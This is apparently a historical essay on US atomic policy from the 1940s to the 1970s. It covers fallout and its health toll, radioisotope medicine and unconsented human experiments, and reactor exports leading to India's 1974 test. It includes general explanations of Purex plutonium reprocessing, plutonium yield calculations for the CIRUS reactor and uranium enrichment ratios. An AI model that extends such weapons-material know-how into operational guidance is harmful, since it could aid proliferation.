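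An "absolutely clean" hydrogen bomb was never realistic, because the bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, and fusion releases neutrons that make nearby soil, air and metal radioactive. A cleaner weapon also gave less explosive power for its weight, so the armed forces had little reason to want one for most targets.

Opponents of a test ban could now argue that stopping the tests would harm people, because it would leave the world with dirtier bombs and no atomic excavation. The argument impressed Eisenhower only briefly. In August 1958 he offered to suspend tests while negotiating a treaty, and the United States stopped that autumn. The clean bomb therefore delayed the suspension by at most sixteen months, and probably by less, since American negotiators also had unresolved disputes with the Soviets over inspection and the production of weapons material.

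The AEC set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to develop the promised peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. Its engineers hoped to dig harbours and a second canal through Central America, and to break up rock that held natural gas. A plan for a harbour in Alaska, Project Chariot, collapsed in 1962 after local Inupiat people and biologists objected. In July that year the 104-kiloton Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater about 1,280 feet across, but it also spread fallout over several states. Three later experiments in New Mexico and Colorado released gas, but it was radioactive and no company sold it. The government ended Plowshare in the 1970s after 27 tests and no commercial use. Its supporters may have been sincere, but a practical benefit was much further away than Eisenhower's visitors had suggested.

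### Who would judge the evidence

The pause in testing did not immediately reduce fallout, because debris from earlier explosions was still coming down from the stratosphere. Strontium-90 levels rose sharply early in 1959. In March Senator Clinton Anderson, who was again chairman of the Joint Committee, released secret letters between Libby and the Defense Department. The military's scientists thought the debris stayed up for about two years. The AEC had earlier estimated seven, and Libby had revised his own estimate to four. The military's scientists also thought that more strontium-90 had fallen on the United States than anywhere else. Libby had recently given a speech on high fallout levels without mentioning the military's findings.

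Libby said the difference was not very important. He was partly right, because strontium-90 decays slowly, with 95 percent remaining after two years and 84 percent after seven. But with a shorter stay, the debris falls in larger annual amounts, so contamination of pastures and milk peaks higher, and short-lived substances have less time to decay on the way down. The AEC's new chairman, John McCone, promised not to tolerate suppression of health information and ordered a review of the agency's secret fallout records. At Joint Committee hearings in May, the AEC released a table showing the fission yields of American, British and Soviet tests, which independent scientists needed to make their own estimates.

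The surgeon general's advisers recommended that the Public Health Service take charge of radiation safety because they thought it "unwise" for one agency to both promote atomic energy and regulate its hazards. Budget officials agreed that the AEC had a credibility problem, but feared that health officials would restrict radiation too much. Eisenhower compromised in August 1959. He had the health department interpret fallout data for the public, and created the Federal Radiation Council, a group of senior officials, to advise him on radiation limits. The council could not bind any agency, and the heads of the AEC and the Defense Department both sat on it, so it was not the independent body that Selove had wanted.

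In December 1958 the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information began collecting children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90 from fallout, under the direction of the physician Louise Reiss. A baby tooth takes in strontium along with calcium while it forms, mostly before birth and in the first year, and keeps it until the tooth falls out about six years later. The committee gathered some 300,000 teeth. In November 1961 Reiss reported in *Science* that strontium-90 had risen in children born in the early 1950s. The survey could not show that any child had become ill, but it gave parents evidence, independent of the AEC, that fallout had entered their own children's bodies.

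### Rules that did not cover the tests

Official radiation limits were becoming stricter in these years. The National Committee on Radiation Protection, an independent expert body, had allowed workers 15 roentgens a year. In 1957 it cut the average to 5 rems a year. The rem takes account of radiation's biological effect, and for X-rays it equals a roentgen. By age *N*, a worker could have received no more than 5 × (*N* − 18) rems in total, or 60 rems at age 30. People outside the plant could receive a tenth of the workers' annual limit. By 1959 the experts had also agreed on an average limit for the whole population of one thirtieth of the workers' limit, or about 0.17 rem a year.

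The AEC made the committee's older limits binding on its licensees, such as companies operating reactors, in February 1957 and the stricter ones in January 1961. Neither set limited how much fallout the government's weapons tests could deposit on a town.

This gap became obvious after the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests in September 1961. Over the next few months, iodine-131 in milk in Des Moines and Minneapolis reached 88 percent of what the Federal Radiation Council's guidelines allowed in a year. In July 1962, American tests in Nevada pushed several daily readings in Utah far above the guidelines. State officials persuaded dairies to put cows on stored feed and turn the most contaminated milk into cheese and butter.

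The council's chairman, Anthony Celebrezze, called such measures "premature" and said the guidelines had not been designed for fallout. The AEC had argued for this interpretation because it feared that applying the guidelines strictly would alarm people and endanger its tests. The council considered allowing ten times as much iodine-131 from fallout, although the source of the iodine makes no difference to the dose a child's thyroid absorbs.

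Harold Knapp, a mathematician at the AEC, estimated in 1962 that children near the Nevada site had received far higher thyroid doses than anyone had realised. He had few early measurements, and some colleagues had genuine scientific objections. But Gordon Dunning, a safety official, also opposed publication because it would make accusations of unsafe testing harder to refute. The AEC published the study anyway in the late summer of 1963, along with the reviewers' criticisms.

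By then the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect on 10 October 1963, about ten years after the AEC identified strontium-90 as the critical long-range hazard. The three governments could still test underground, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

### How many people fallout harmed

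In June 1962 the Federal Radiation Council gave the government's first public estimate of the harm from fallout. It attributed about 40 of the country's 1.7 million annual deaths to cancer or leukaemia caused by fallout, and expected 110 serious birth defects over thirty years. At 40 deaths a year, the total over seventy years would be 2,800.

Later government estimates are higher. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control reconstructed Americans' doses from weather records and fallout measurements, then applied cancer rates from the atomic bomb survivors and other exposed groups. Their work in the early 2000s suggested that external radiation from global and Nevada fallout would eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

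The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests alone would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers among Americans, with a central figure of 49,000. The range is wide because nobody had measured the iodine in most of the milk and because a child's dose depended on how much milk the child drank. Most people survive thyroid cancer, so these figures are not comparable with the estimates of deaths.

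In 2017 the economist Keith Meyers compared death rates in American counties with more and less fallout in their milk, and estimated that fallout caused between 340,000 and 690,000 extra deaths from 1951 to 1973. His method can detect harm that dose models miss, but it can also attribute deaths to fallout that were caused by other differences between counties. The gap between his estimate and the government's is too large to be explained by sampling error, and the dose-based estimates fit better with research on other exposed groups.

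In 1991, the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that fallout from weapons tests would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million in the long run. It multiplied the total dose to humanity by a standard cancer risk per unit of dose. Much of the later toll would come from very small doses of carbon-14 over thousands of years. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that no dose is too small to cause cancer, which the witnesses in 1957 could not settle.

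The Marshall Islanders suffered much more in proportion to their numbers. The National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout caused up to 1.6 percent of all cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive. Among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, the share was 55 percent.

The American government was slow to compensate people exposed to fallout. It paid no Bravo victims in the Marshall Islands until the mid-1960s, and a tribunal it later funded there ran out of money with most of its awards unpaid. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act for Americans in 1990, let it lapse in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025. The Act now pays $100,000 to people who lived downwind of the tests for a required period and developed one of the listed cancers. They don't have to prove that fallout caused the cancer. The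 Act covers all of Utah, New Mexico and Idaho and parts of Nevada and Arizona, but not the Marshall Islands. Claims are due by the end of 2027.

### Optimism, weapons and secrecy

The officials who resisted limits on fallout usually gave military reasons. In April 1954, two months after Bravo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a pause in testing because they thought the Soviets might catch up and expected "far-reaching" military disadvantages. At the 1957 hearings Libby defended the risk as necessary for the survival of the free world, without appealing to cheap electricity or cures.

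Libby could be very optimistic about peaceful uses when the subject was regulation. Early in 1955 he told his fellow commissioners that "unnecessary regulation" might kill atomic energy's great benefit to mankind before it was born. Such optimism clearly hindered some rules, mostly those for reactors and isotopes, but stopping weapons tests would not have prevented anyone from building a power station.

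The events of 1961 and 1962 are even harder to blame on optimism. President John F. Kennedy took fallout seriously. In February 1961 Charles Dunham, the AEC's medical director, told him privately that if testing had continued at the 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble". No AEC official had said this in public. Kennedy hesitated for months after the Soviets resumed testing, then ordered atmospheric tests anyway because he feared losing the American lead in weapons. In a poll in March 1962, 66 percent of Americans supported him.

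Secrecy probably delayed outside checks more than it delayed the test ban. Scientists could not properly challenge the AEC's estimates until they had its data on bones, bomb yields and the stratosphere, and the AEC released much of this only under pressure. Better information might have led to earlier milk monitoring and simple precautions such as giving cows stored feed, which would have protected children from iodine-131 even while the tests went on. The Public Health Service did not begin to measure iodine-131 in milk until 1957, three years after scientists had recognised the hazard and after most of the atmospheric tests in Nevada that exposed children to it.

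## Radioisotopes and the promise of cures

Iodine-131, the isotope that reached children in their milk, was also the one the AEC shipped most often to hospitals. It was one of dozens of radioisotopes, or radioactive forms of ordinary elements, that reactors could make cheaply. In the late 1940s, atomic electricity was still years away, but doctors were already giving radioisotopes to patients, and the AEC cited them as proof that atomic energy could benefit people.

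### The first shipments

On 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, dozens of reporters gathered around a stage in front of the reactor at Oak Ridge to watch the wartime bomb project deliver the first radioisotope it had sold. The buyer, a cancer hospital in St. Louis, received one millicurie of carbon-14 for research, as Bumpus recounts in *Taking aim at disease* (2024). (A millicurie is roughly the radioactivity of a milligram of radium.) Time magazine gave the price as $367 and said the isotope "will not cure cancer."

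Paul Aebersold, a physicist who had worked on the bomb project, ran the distribution programme, which the AEC took over in January 1947. Before the war, physicists had made radioisotopes in cyclotrons, machines that fire charged particles at a target, and the supply was small and expensive. A reactor produces more neutrons than it needs to sustain its chain reaction, and workers at Oak Ridge used the extra ones to make radioisotopes. They pushed samples into the reactor in aluminium tubes, where some of the atoms absorbed neutrons and became radioactive. They made phosphorus-32 from sulphur and carbon-14 from a nitrogen compound, and extracted iodine-131 from used uranium.

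By November 1952 Oak Ridge had sent out about 31,000 shipments of radioisotopes, two thirds of them iodine-131 or phosphorus-32. The total had reached nearly 64,000 by 1955, according to *Life Atomic* (Creager 2013), the main history of the programme. Two and a half years into the programme, Aebersold counted 80 institutions that routinely used iodine-131 or phosphorus-32 on patients, up from little more than a dozen before the war (*Production and Availability of Radioisotopes*).

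The AEC worked hard to create this demand. It advertised, trained users, sold the most popular isotopes below cost and, from 1948, gave some away for work on cancer. In Inside Science's *A Forgotten Legacy*, the historian Angela Creager said she doubted radioisotopes would have spread so widely without the promotion.

Medicine was useful to the Atomic Energy Commission because the public associated nuclear physics with weapons but saw biology and medicine as peaceful, as Creager (2009) found in *Radioisotopes as political instruments, 1946–1953*. A Department of Energy history calls biomedical research the agency's "proud public face". In 1951 the agency's staff drafted a press release that described isotopes as atomic energy's most important contribution to peacetime welfare. That was probably true, because atomic energy had made few other peacetime contributions by then.

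The AEC was less generous abroad and at first refused all foreign orders. By mid-1947 it had 96 waiting, 73 of them for medical research and treatment. That August the commissioners voted four to one to allow exports. Strauss, not yet chairman, voted against because he feared that other countries would use the isotopes for military work. In 1949 he and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper objected to one millicurie of radioactive iron sent to a Norwegian defence laboratory. Oppenheimer told Congress that isotopes were about as useful for military atomic work as a shovel. Britain and Canada sold theirs with fewer conditions and took much of the market, so the American restrictions kept isotopes from patients for a time and did little to protect anyone.

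Under Eisenhower, the US government stopped treating isotopes as a security risk and used them to build goodwill abroad. In Taiwan, radioactive iodine for overactive thyroids became a model cure of Atoms for Peace, according to *Competing with the colonial scalpel* (2026).

### How a tracer works, and how cobalt treats a tumour

A tracer works because the body handles a radioactive atom just as it handles a stable atom of the same element. Like stable iodine, iodine-131 gathers in the thyroid, and a counter outside the neck can detect some of its radiation.

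A doctor tests a thyroid by giving the patient a tiny amount of iodine-131 and measuring the radiation from the neck a day later. Suppose the counter registers 23 percent of what the full dose gave at the start. Iodine-131 loses about 8 percent of its radioactivity in a day, so the gland must have taken up 23 ÷ 0.92, or 25 percent, of the iodine, which is within the usual range for a healthy thyroid. An overactive thyroid might take up 60 percent.

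The same substance can also treat the thyroid. The doctor gives perhaps a thousand times as much, and the iodine releases fast electrons that destroy thyroid cells. The electrons travel only a millimetre or two through tissue, so they leave most of the neck unharmed.

Cobalt-60 treats tumours from outside the body with penetrating gamma rays. Ordinary cobalt becomes cobalt-60 when it absorbs a neutron, and the cobalt-60 then loses half its radioactivity about every five years. Late in 1949 Leonard Grimmett, a physicist working for the M. D. Anderson cancer hospital in Houston, visited Oak Ridge to ask for 10 curies of it, about as much radioactivity as the radium in the machines he had designed before the war. Aebersold thought a few hundred curies might be available, and the head of Oak Ridge's medical division rounded the figure up to 1,000.

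In a cobalt machine, the radioactive cobalt sits inside a thick metal shield. The operator opens a shutter and aims the beam at the tumour, where the rays damage the cells' DNA. Aiming from several directions spares healthy tissue. If four equal beams cross at the tumour, it receives about four times as much radiation as the tissue along each beam. Doctors also spread the treatment over several weeks, because healthy cells usually repair the damage better than cancer cells do. Canadian hospitals first treated patients with these machines in 1951. The machines became standard equipment around the world, but electrically powered accelerators later replaced them in richer countries.

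### Cures and tools

The hope that isotopes would cure cancer had some basis. In December 1946 doctors in New York reported that radioactive iodine had helped a man whose thyroid cancer had spread. If iodine could carry radiation to one kind of cancer, other substances might carry it to the rest.

But hardly any other tissue collects a particular element as strongly as the thyroid collects iodine, and even some thyroid cancers do not take it up. Phosphorus-32 helped patients with certain blood diseases, but it also raised their risk of leukaemia, and doctors largely stopped using it when better drugs became available.

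Aebersold's own claims had been more careful than the publicity. He expected isotopes to be most valuable for advancing medical knowledge in general, and he was right. In 1952, for example, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA of a virus with radioactive phosphorus and its protein with radioactive sulphur. When the virus infected bacteria, most of the phosphorus went in and most of the sulphur stayed outside. This was strong evidence that genes are made of DNA.

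Doctors worldwide now carry out between 40 and 50 million nuclear medicine procedures a year, about nine in ten of them for diagnosis. Most procedures use technetium-99m, which played no part in the promises of the 1940s. Its half-life is only six hours, but in the late 1950s researchers at Brookhaven worked out a practical way to supply it to hospitals.

Drugs that carry radiation to other cancers came later. In a trial published in 2021, men with advanced prostate cancer who received one containing lutetium-177 typically lived 15.3 months, compared with 11.3 months for those who didn't. Four more months is valuable to a dying patient, but the treatment took 75 years to arrive and is well short of the cure people had hoped for. Oak Ridge now produces actinium-225, which researchers are testing for similar treatments.

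The AEC and its allies made similar promises about food. Gamma rays from cobalt-60 kill insects and bacteria in food without making it radioactive, and the army hoped to feed soldiers meat that would keep without refrigeration. American regulators approved irradiated bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval five years later because of doubts about the safety tests. Spice companies use the method today, but most shoppers rarely come across it. Plant breeders had more success. They exposed seeds or growing plants to radiation, which causes random mutations, and kept the few plants that turned out better. Breeders have produced more than 3,000 crop varieties, including popular kinds of rice, barley and grapefruit, by inducing mutations, mostly with radiation. These varieties have raised some farmers' yields but have not ended hunger.

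### Permission to buy

Anyone ordering radioisotopes for use on people had to say how they would use them, and the Subcommittee on Human Applications, a small group of AEC and outside experts, reviewed each request. Physicians needed experience with radiation or a partner who had it. Their hospital needed proper equipment and, before long, its own isotope committee, which had to approve the work first. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a presidential panel that reported in 1995, described this system in *The AEC Assumes Responsibility for Radioisotope Distribution*.

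By early 1949, there were enough isotopes but too few people trained to use them. In 1950, the AEC trained 194 scientists and technicians in a four-week radiation safety course, according to *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*, which adds that the agency encouraged early isotope researchers to promote the peaceful atom enthusiastically. Safety and promotion helped each other, because the AEC could not sell isotopes to people who did not know how to handle them.

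Aebersold wrote that the AEC had "two opposing purposes", to make isotopes widely available and to limit them enough to keep them safe. The agency later faced the same conflict over reactors. The subcommittee took the second purpose seriously. When researchers wanted to give children up to 1 microcurie (a millionth of a curie) of phosphorus-32 per kilogram of body weight to measure their blood volume, three of the four members approved. The fourth replied late with objections, and the subcommittee then told the researchers to explain why they needed children at all and to stay below half a microcurie per kilogram.

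The AEC could also punish users. When a company called Tracerlab used iodine-131 in a human study without proper review, the agency threatened to stop sending it radioisotopes, even though nobody was hurt. Losing the supply would have put the company out of business, and its president told employees that anyone who repeated the violation would be fired.

The AEC's own laboratories did not always send their human experiments to the subcommittee, and in July 1950 the agency's general manager had to order them to use the same form as outside buyers. The formal regulations of 1951 exempted AEC facilities and set no dose limits for patients. But outside users had been required to get approval since the first shipment, so there was almost no delay by the measure used for the other cases.

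### Patients who were not asked

The AEC was much slower to make sure that research subjects had consented. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters setting out strong consent requirements for research by AEC contractors. The advisory committee's *ACHRE Report* found no evidence that the isotopes division ever applied them. In 1949 the division required consent only from very sick patients who would receive unusually large doses. Until 1956, its guide did not restrict experiments on healthy people to volunteers who knew the purpose of the study and the effects of radiation. In 1965 researchers could still proceed without consent if they judged that asking for it was not feasible or would be bad for the subject.

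At the Walter E. Fernald State School in Massachusetts, an institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers used radioactive calcium to study how the body handles the mineral. A letter to parents described the children's participation as voluntary but did not mention radioactivity. The researchers took no reply as permission. The AEC allowed them to give one ten-year-old, who had a fatal disease, fifty times as much radioactive calcium as the other subjects received. The safety review worked as the AEC intended, but it did not cover whether the child or the parents had agreed.

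Other experiments were unrelated to the isotope programme. In the 1940s, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how long it stays in the body, which mattered for the safety of bomb workers. Democracy Now!, describing the reporter Eileen Welsome's investigation, says the patients did not know they were being injected with plutonium. It also reports that a clinic in Tennessee gave 829 pregnant women drinks containing radioactive iron. By 1948, Joseph Hamilton, whose group in California carried out some of the plutonium injections, was on the subcommittee that reviewed other researchers' experiments.

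The AEC hid bad news to protect its reputation. In April 1947 one of its officials told staff not to release documents about human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a 1986 report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described many experiments, but the presidential committee started work only in 1994, after Welsome published the names of some of the plutonium patients. The committee identified nearly 4,000 federally sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of tracer that probably did no physical harm, but some raised children's risk of thyroid cancer.

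Doctors at the time often experimented on patients without asking them, including with treatments that had nothing to do with radiation, so optimism about the atom probably wasn't the main reason consent was missing in the radiation experiments. Secrecy did more than optimism did to delay an outside investigation.

### Why the safety rules came early

Doctors already knew that radiation could kill. In the 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium had died of bone disease and cancer, so the need for rules was clear before the first isotope accident.

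The AEC could also easily refuse an isotope order, because each one was small and the agency had thousands of others. It had only a handful of proposals in the reactor programme, each worth tens of millions of dollars, and losing one was a public embarrassment. Military officials had little reason to fight the rules either, since a hospital's wait for iodine did not delay a weapons test.

Users also needed regular new supplies, because iodine-131 decays so quickly that a hospital that broke the rules could not rely on its existing stock for long. Doctors already had professional societies, licences and colleagues who could judge their work. The AEC used all of these, which gave it many more people to check on users than it could have hired. Its review group became a permanent advisory committee in 1959 and still advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the NRC's *ACMUI History*.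 By 1996 a committee of the National Academies was arguing that the burden some of the rules placed on patients outweighed their benefits.

Much of this control depended on the AEC being the supplier. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States began helping other countries build research reactors, which they could use to make their own isotopes.

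## Reactor exports, safeguards and India's 1974 test

Most countries that acquired a reactor under Atoms for Peace bought it from another government or received it as a gift. Eisenhower had wanted an international agency to distribute the fuel from a common pool. The agency opened, but the pool supplied little fuel, and the deals that replaced it were much harder to police.

### What became of the fuel bank

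The International Atomic Energy Agency started work in Vienna in 1957. Its statute still allowed it to receive, store and distribute nuclear material. The United States offered it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The Agency now treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so the Soviet offer amounted to about two bombs' worth. Henry Sokolski, a critic of nuclear exports, notes in Persuasion's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* that the United States and the Soviet Union never made the joint contributions Eisenhower had proposed.

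Other countries had little use for the bank either. In 1959 Japan got three tons of natural uranium from Canada through the Agency for a research reactor, but few governments followed. Most could get fuel directly from the United States, often with a reactor and help paying for it.

Something like Eisenhower's exchange eventually happened. From 1993 to 2013 the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each. But this was a commercial deal between two governments that had stopped being enemies, and Sokolski points out that it did not stop Russia or China from building up their forces later. The Agency now also has a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, but it holds low-enriched uranium for power stations whose usual supplier cuts them off and was never meant to reduce any country's arsenal.

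### Agreements, training and small reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the United States export nuclear technology and material to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. In June 1955 Eisenhower offered friendly countries half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. Turkey signed the first agreement that month. The United States soon had agreements with more than two dozen countries, according to the political scientist Peter Lavoy in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. It also opened a school for foreign engineers at its Argonne laboratory near Chicago. Between 1955 and 1974 about 1,100 Indians trained at American nuclear facilities.

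The government also advertised. Late in 1955 nearly two million people at a trade fair in New Delhi visited an American exhibit that had working models and a reactor diagram thirty feet high. Lavoy thinks such efforts created a desire for nuclear research in countries that had no programme before, including Argentina, Brazil and Pakistan.

A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments, training and making isotopes, and its heat goes unused. One popular American model, the TRIGA, came from General Atomic, a division of the company that had commissioned the Atoms for Peace posters. Its designers wanted students to be able to run it safely, so they mixed hydrogen into the fuel. When the fuel gets hot, the hydrogen speeds up the neutrons, fewer of them split uranium, and the reaction dies down without anyone touching a control. General Atomic eventually sold 66 TRIGAs in 24 countries,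 including the United States.

That design dealt very well with accidents, but it did nothing to stop a government from taking the fuel. The first American agreements limited that risk by letting a country have only a few kilograms of uranium-235 at a time, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent. But scientists wanted more neutrons from a smaller core, and within a few years the United States was shipping uranium enriched to 90 percent and above, which is bomb material. It sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the Soviet Union sent more than 11 tons to its customers.

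### What officials were told

In 1946 Lilienthal's panel warned that peaceful and military atomic energy depend on much the same industry. The Soviet government made a similar point in a note to Washington in April 1954, saying that countries could use the peaceful application of atomic energy to increase their production of weapons. In Geneva that spring, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reportedly asked Secretary of State Dulles more bluntly why the United States proposed to spread bomb material around the world. Gerard Smith, who advised Dulles on atomic affairs, later recalled having to explain to him that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did.

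That story depends mostly on Smith's memory, but the note confirms its substance. Dulles had some reason to discount the warning, because the Soviets wanted governments to renounce the bomb before they discussed sharing anything, and any objection to the American plan served that position.

He could not so easily discount Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate in physics who chaired the AEC's own scientific advisory committee. In September 1955 Rabi told Smith that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would start making nuclear weapons once it had some plutonium.

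American policy already included controls. A National Security Council paper of March 1955 said that recipients should "ordinarily" return their used fuel to the United States for processing, account for their material, admit inspectors, and later accept the Agency's safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection to detect any diversion to weapons. Lavoy found that American officials did not enforce these conditions strictly and that other suppliers asked for less. He blames wishful thinking by officials, who were too confident that they could control what their customers did and paid too little attention to why those customers might want a bomb.

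### The reactor at Trombay

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, was already convinced of the value of reactors, and he accepted a large one from Canada under its aid programme for Asia. The two governments signed the agreement in April 1956. The reactor was a version of Canada's NRX research reactor, with a heat output of 40 megawatts, and stood at Trombay, near Bombay. It was named CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, U.S., with "U.S." included because the Americans supplied the heavy water.

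Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor that uses heavy water as a moderator can run on natural uranium, so its owner doesn't need to enrich uranium or buy enriched fuel. India mined uranium and learned to make fuel rods from it, so once CIRUS had its heavy water, no foreign supplier could easily shut the reactor down.

Lavoy dates the American sale of heavy water to February 1955 and puts it at 10 tons, though other accounts give a total of about 21. He writes that Washington was so eager to please India that it offered the heavy water years before the reactor could use it. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union and China to court India, and the sale was a way to compete with them.

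India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and it gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. Neither supplier got the right to inspect. When Washington offered India a standard research reactor in May 1955, Bhabha turned it down and asked for a power reactor without the usual safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". American officials refused to sell a power reactor on those terms, though they had already sold heavy water for a reactor better suited to making plutonium.

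### From spent fuel to a bomb

To use plutonium in a bomb, engineers must first separate it from the used fuel, a process called reprocessing. Indian engineers built a reprocessing plant at Trombay that began operating in 1964. It used Purex, a method that American chemists had developed and scientists had discussed openly at the 1955 Geneva conference. An American firm, Vitro International, helped with the plans.

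In Purex, workers chop up the fuel behind thick shielding and dissolve it in nitric acid. They mix the solution with an oily solvent that takes up uranium and plutonium but leaves most of the radioactive fission products in the acid. They change the plutonium chemically so that it goes back into water while the uranium stays in the solvent. The steps were familiar industrial chemistry, and the main difficulty was doing them by remote control.

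The amount of plutonium involved is easy to estimate. A reactor has to split about one gram of uranium to produce a megawatt of heat for a day. One neutron from each fission keeps the chain reaction going, and in a reactor like CIRUS uranium-238 captures most of the others, so a net 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day is a reasonable figure. At full power CIRUS therefore made

40 × 0.9 = 36 grams a day, or 36 × 365 = 13,140 grams a year.

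Running at full power for a year, CIRUS could make about 13 kilograms of plutonium. No reactor runs at full power all year, and at 70 percent of capacity it would make about 9 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture, and CIRUS could make that much in 222 days at full power. India's device probably used about 6 kilograms. A one-megawatt research reactor, a common size for a university, would need 24 years of continuous running to make 8 kilograms, even if it produced as much plutonium per unit of energy as CIRUS.

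The reactor's size should therefore have worried the suppliers as much as Bhabha's attitude to inspection. CIRUS started up in 1960 and took about three years to reach full power. But even at half its rated output it could have made more than 60 kilograms of plutonium over the next ten years.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device underground in the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that it had broken no promise. The United States had already told India in 1970 that it would regard such an explosion as a breach of the heavy-water contract, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had given Indira Gandhi a similar warning in 1971. But India's original promises to the two suppliers had not defined "peaceful". India could also defend the test in the optimistic language of the American AEC, which had spent years telling the world,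 through Project Plowshare, that nuclear explosives could dig canals and release natural gas.

India's rivalry with China explains why it wanted the capability better than the promises of cheap power and peaceful explosions do. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested its first bomb in October 1964, and Indian politicians began to argue openly for a weapon. Lavoy writes that American officials never suspected Bhabha of trying to build a bomb, although he had asked them for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions soon after Eisenhower's speech. They replied that they were "emphatically not interested".

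India accepted inspection at Tarapur, its first nuclear power station, because it could not otherwise get the reactors or their enriched fuel. The United States provided India with more than $93 million in atomic loans and grants between 1954 and 1974, and three-quarters of it went to Tarapur. The same government and scientists used plutonium from CIRUS, which nobody had the right to inspect, rather than from Tarapur for India's first nuclear explosion in 1974.

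### How safeguards work

The Agency adopted its first safeguards system in 1961. It covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, a limit the Agency dropped a few years later. Inspectors could visit only the plants that a supplier or the owner had agreed to place under the system, so a country with an inspected reactor could have another nearby that inspectors had never seen.

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 89.5, they have half a kilogram to explain. Some of the difference may be stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error. The larger the plant, the larger the normal error, so a missing 8 kilograms is harder to notice at a factory that handles several tons than at a reactor whose fuel rods an inspector can count. Seals and cameras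 help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking the material. The system works by making discovery likely, and its strength depends on how other governments respond.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, went much further. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes under safeguards, wherever it came from. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate disarmament. Every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include the enrichment and reprocessing plants that make bomb material. India refused to sign, so the treaty did not apply to CIRUS.

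The treaty took effect 24 years after the Lilienthal panel's warning and more than 14 years after Rabi's. Congress did act in the meantime, passing an export ban within months of the panel's 1946 report, but it relaxed the ban in 1954. The longer gap began that year, when customers started making promises that nobody yet had a general right to check.

India's test led suppliers to close some of that gap. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published common rules for nuclear exports, which called for special restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. That year Congress went further and required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including those they had built themselves. The suppliers' group adopted that rule in 1992, 18 years after the test.

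Governments have sometimes set the rules aside when their foreign policy changed. In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted a closer partnership with India. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or planned, under safeguards and to shut down CIRUS. The reactor closed at the end of 2010 after fifty years in operation, and international inspectors never had the right to visit it.

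### Getting the uranium back

In 1978 the Department of Energy started a programme at Argonne to replace highly enriched research-reactor fuel with fuel enriched to just under 20 percent. Reactor operators did not want to lose neutrons, so the new fuel had to contain about as much uranium-235 in the same space. Matching the uranium-235 in 93 percent enriched fuel takes about 4.7 times as much uranium overall at 19.75 percent enrichment, and engineers spent decades developing fuels dense enough to hold it.

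The United States also took back fuel it had exported, and from 2002 it helped Russia do the same. The American agency in charge says it has removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from dozens of countries. The United States and Russia together had exported more than 36 tons. Reactors used up some of the rest, and some is still in storage.

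Iran received one of these reactors, a 5-megawatt model that started up in Tehran in 1967 on American fuel enriched to 93 percent. The United States stopped supplying the fuel after the 1979 revolution. Argentina later redesigned the core to use fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, and Iran has used the reactor mainly for research and medical isotopes. The reactor could make very little plutonium, but Iran cited its need for fuel when it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent in 2010.

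Enriching uranium to 20 percent was a bigger step towards a bomb than it sounds. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235, while 20 percent uranium contains only four, so the enrichment plant has already removed nearly all of the atoms a bomb-maker wants removed. Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025 hit Iran's enrichment plants but left the Tehran reactor intact.

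### Counting cases

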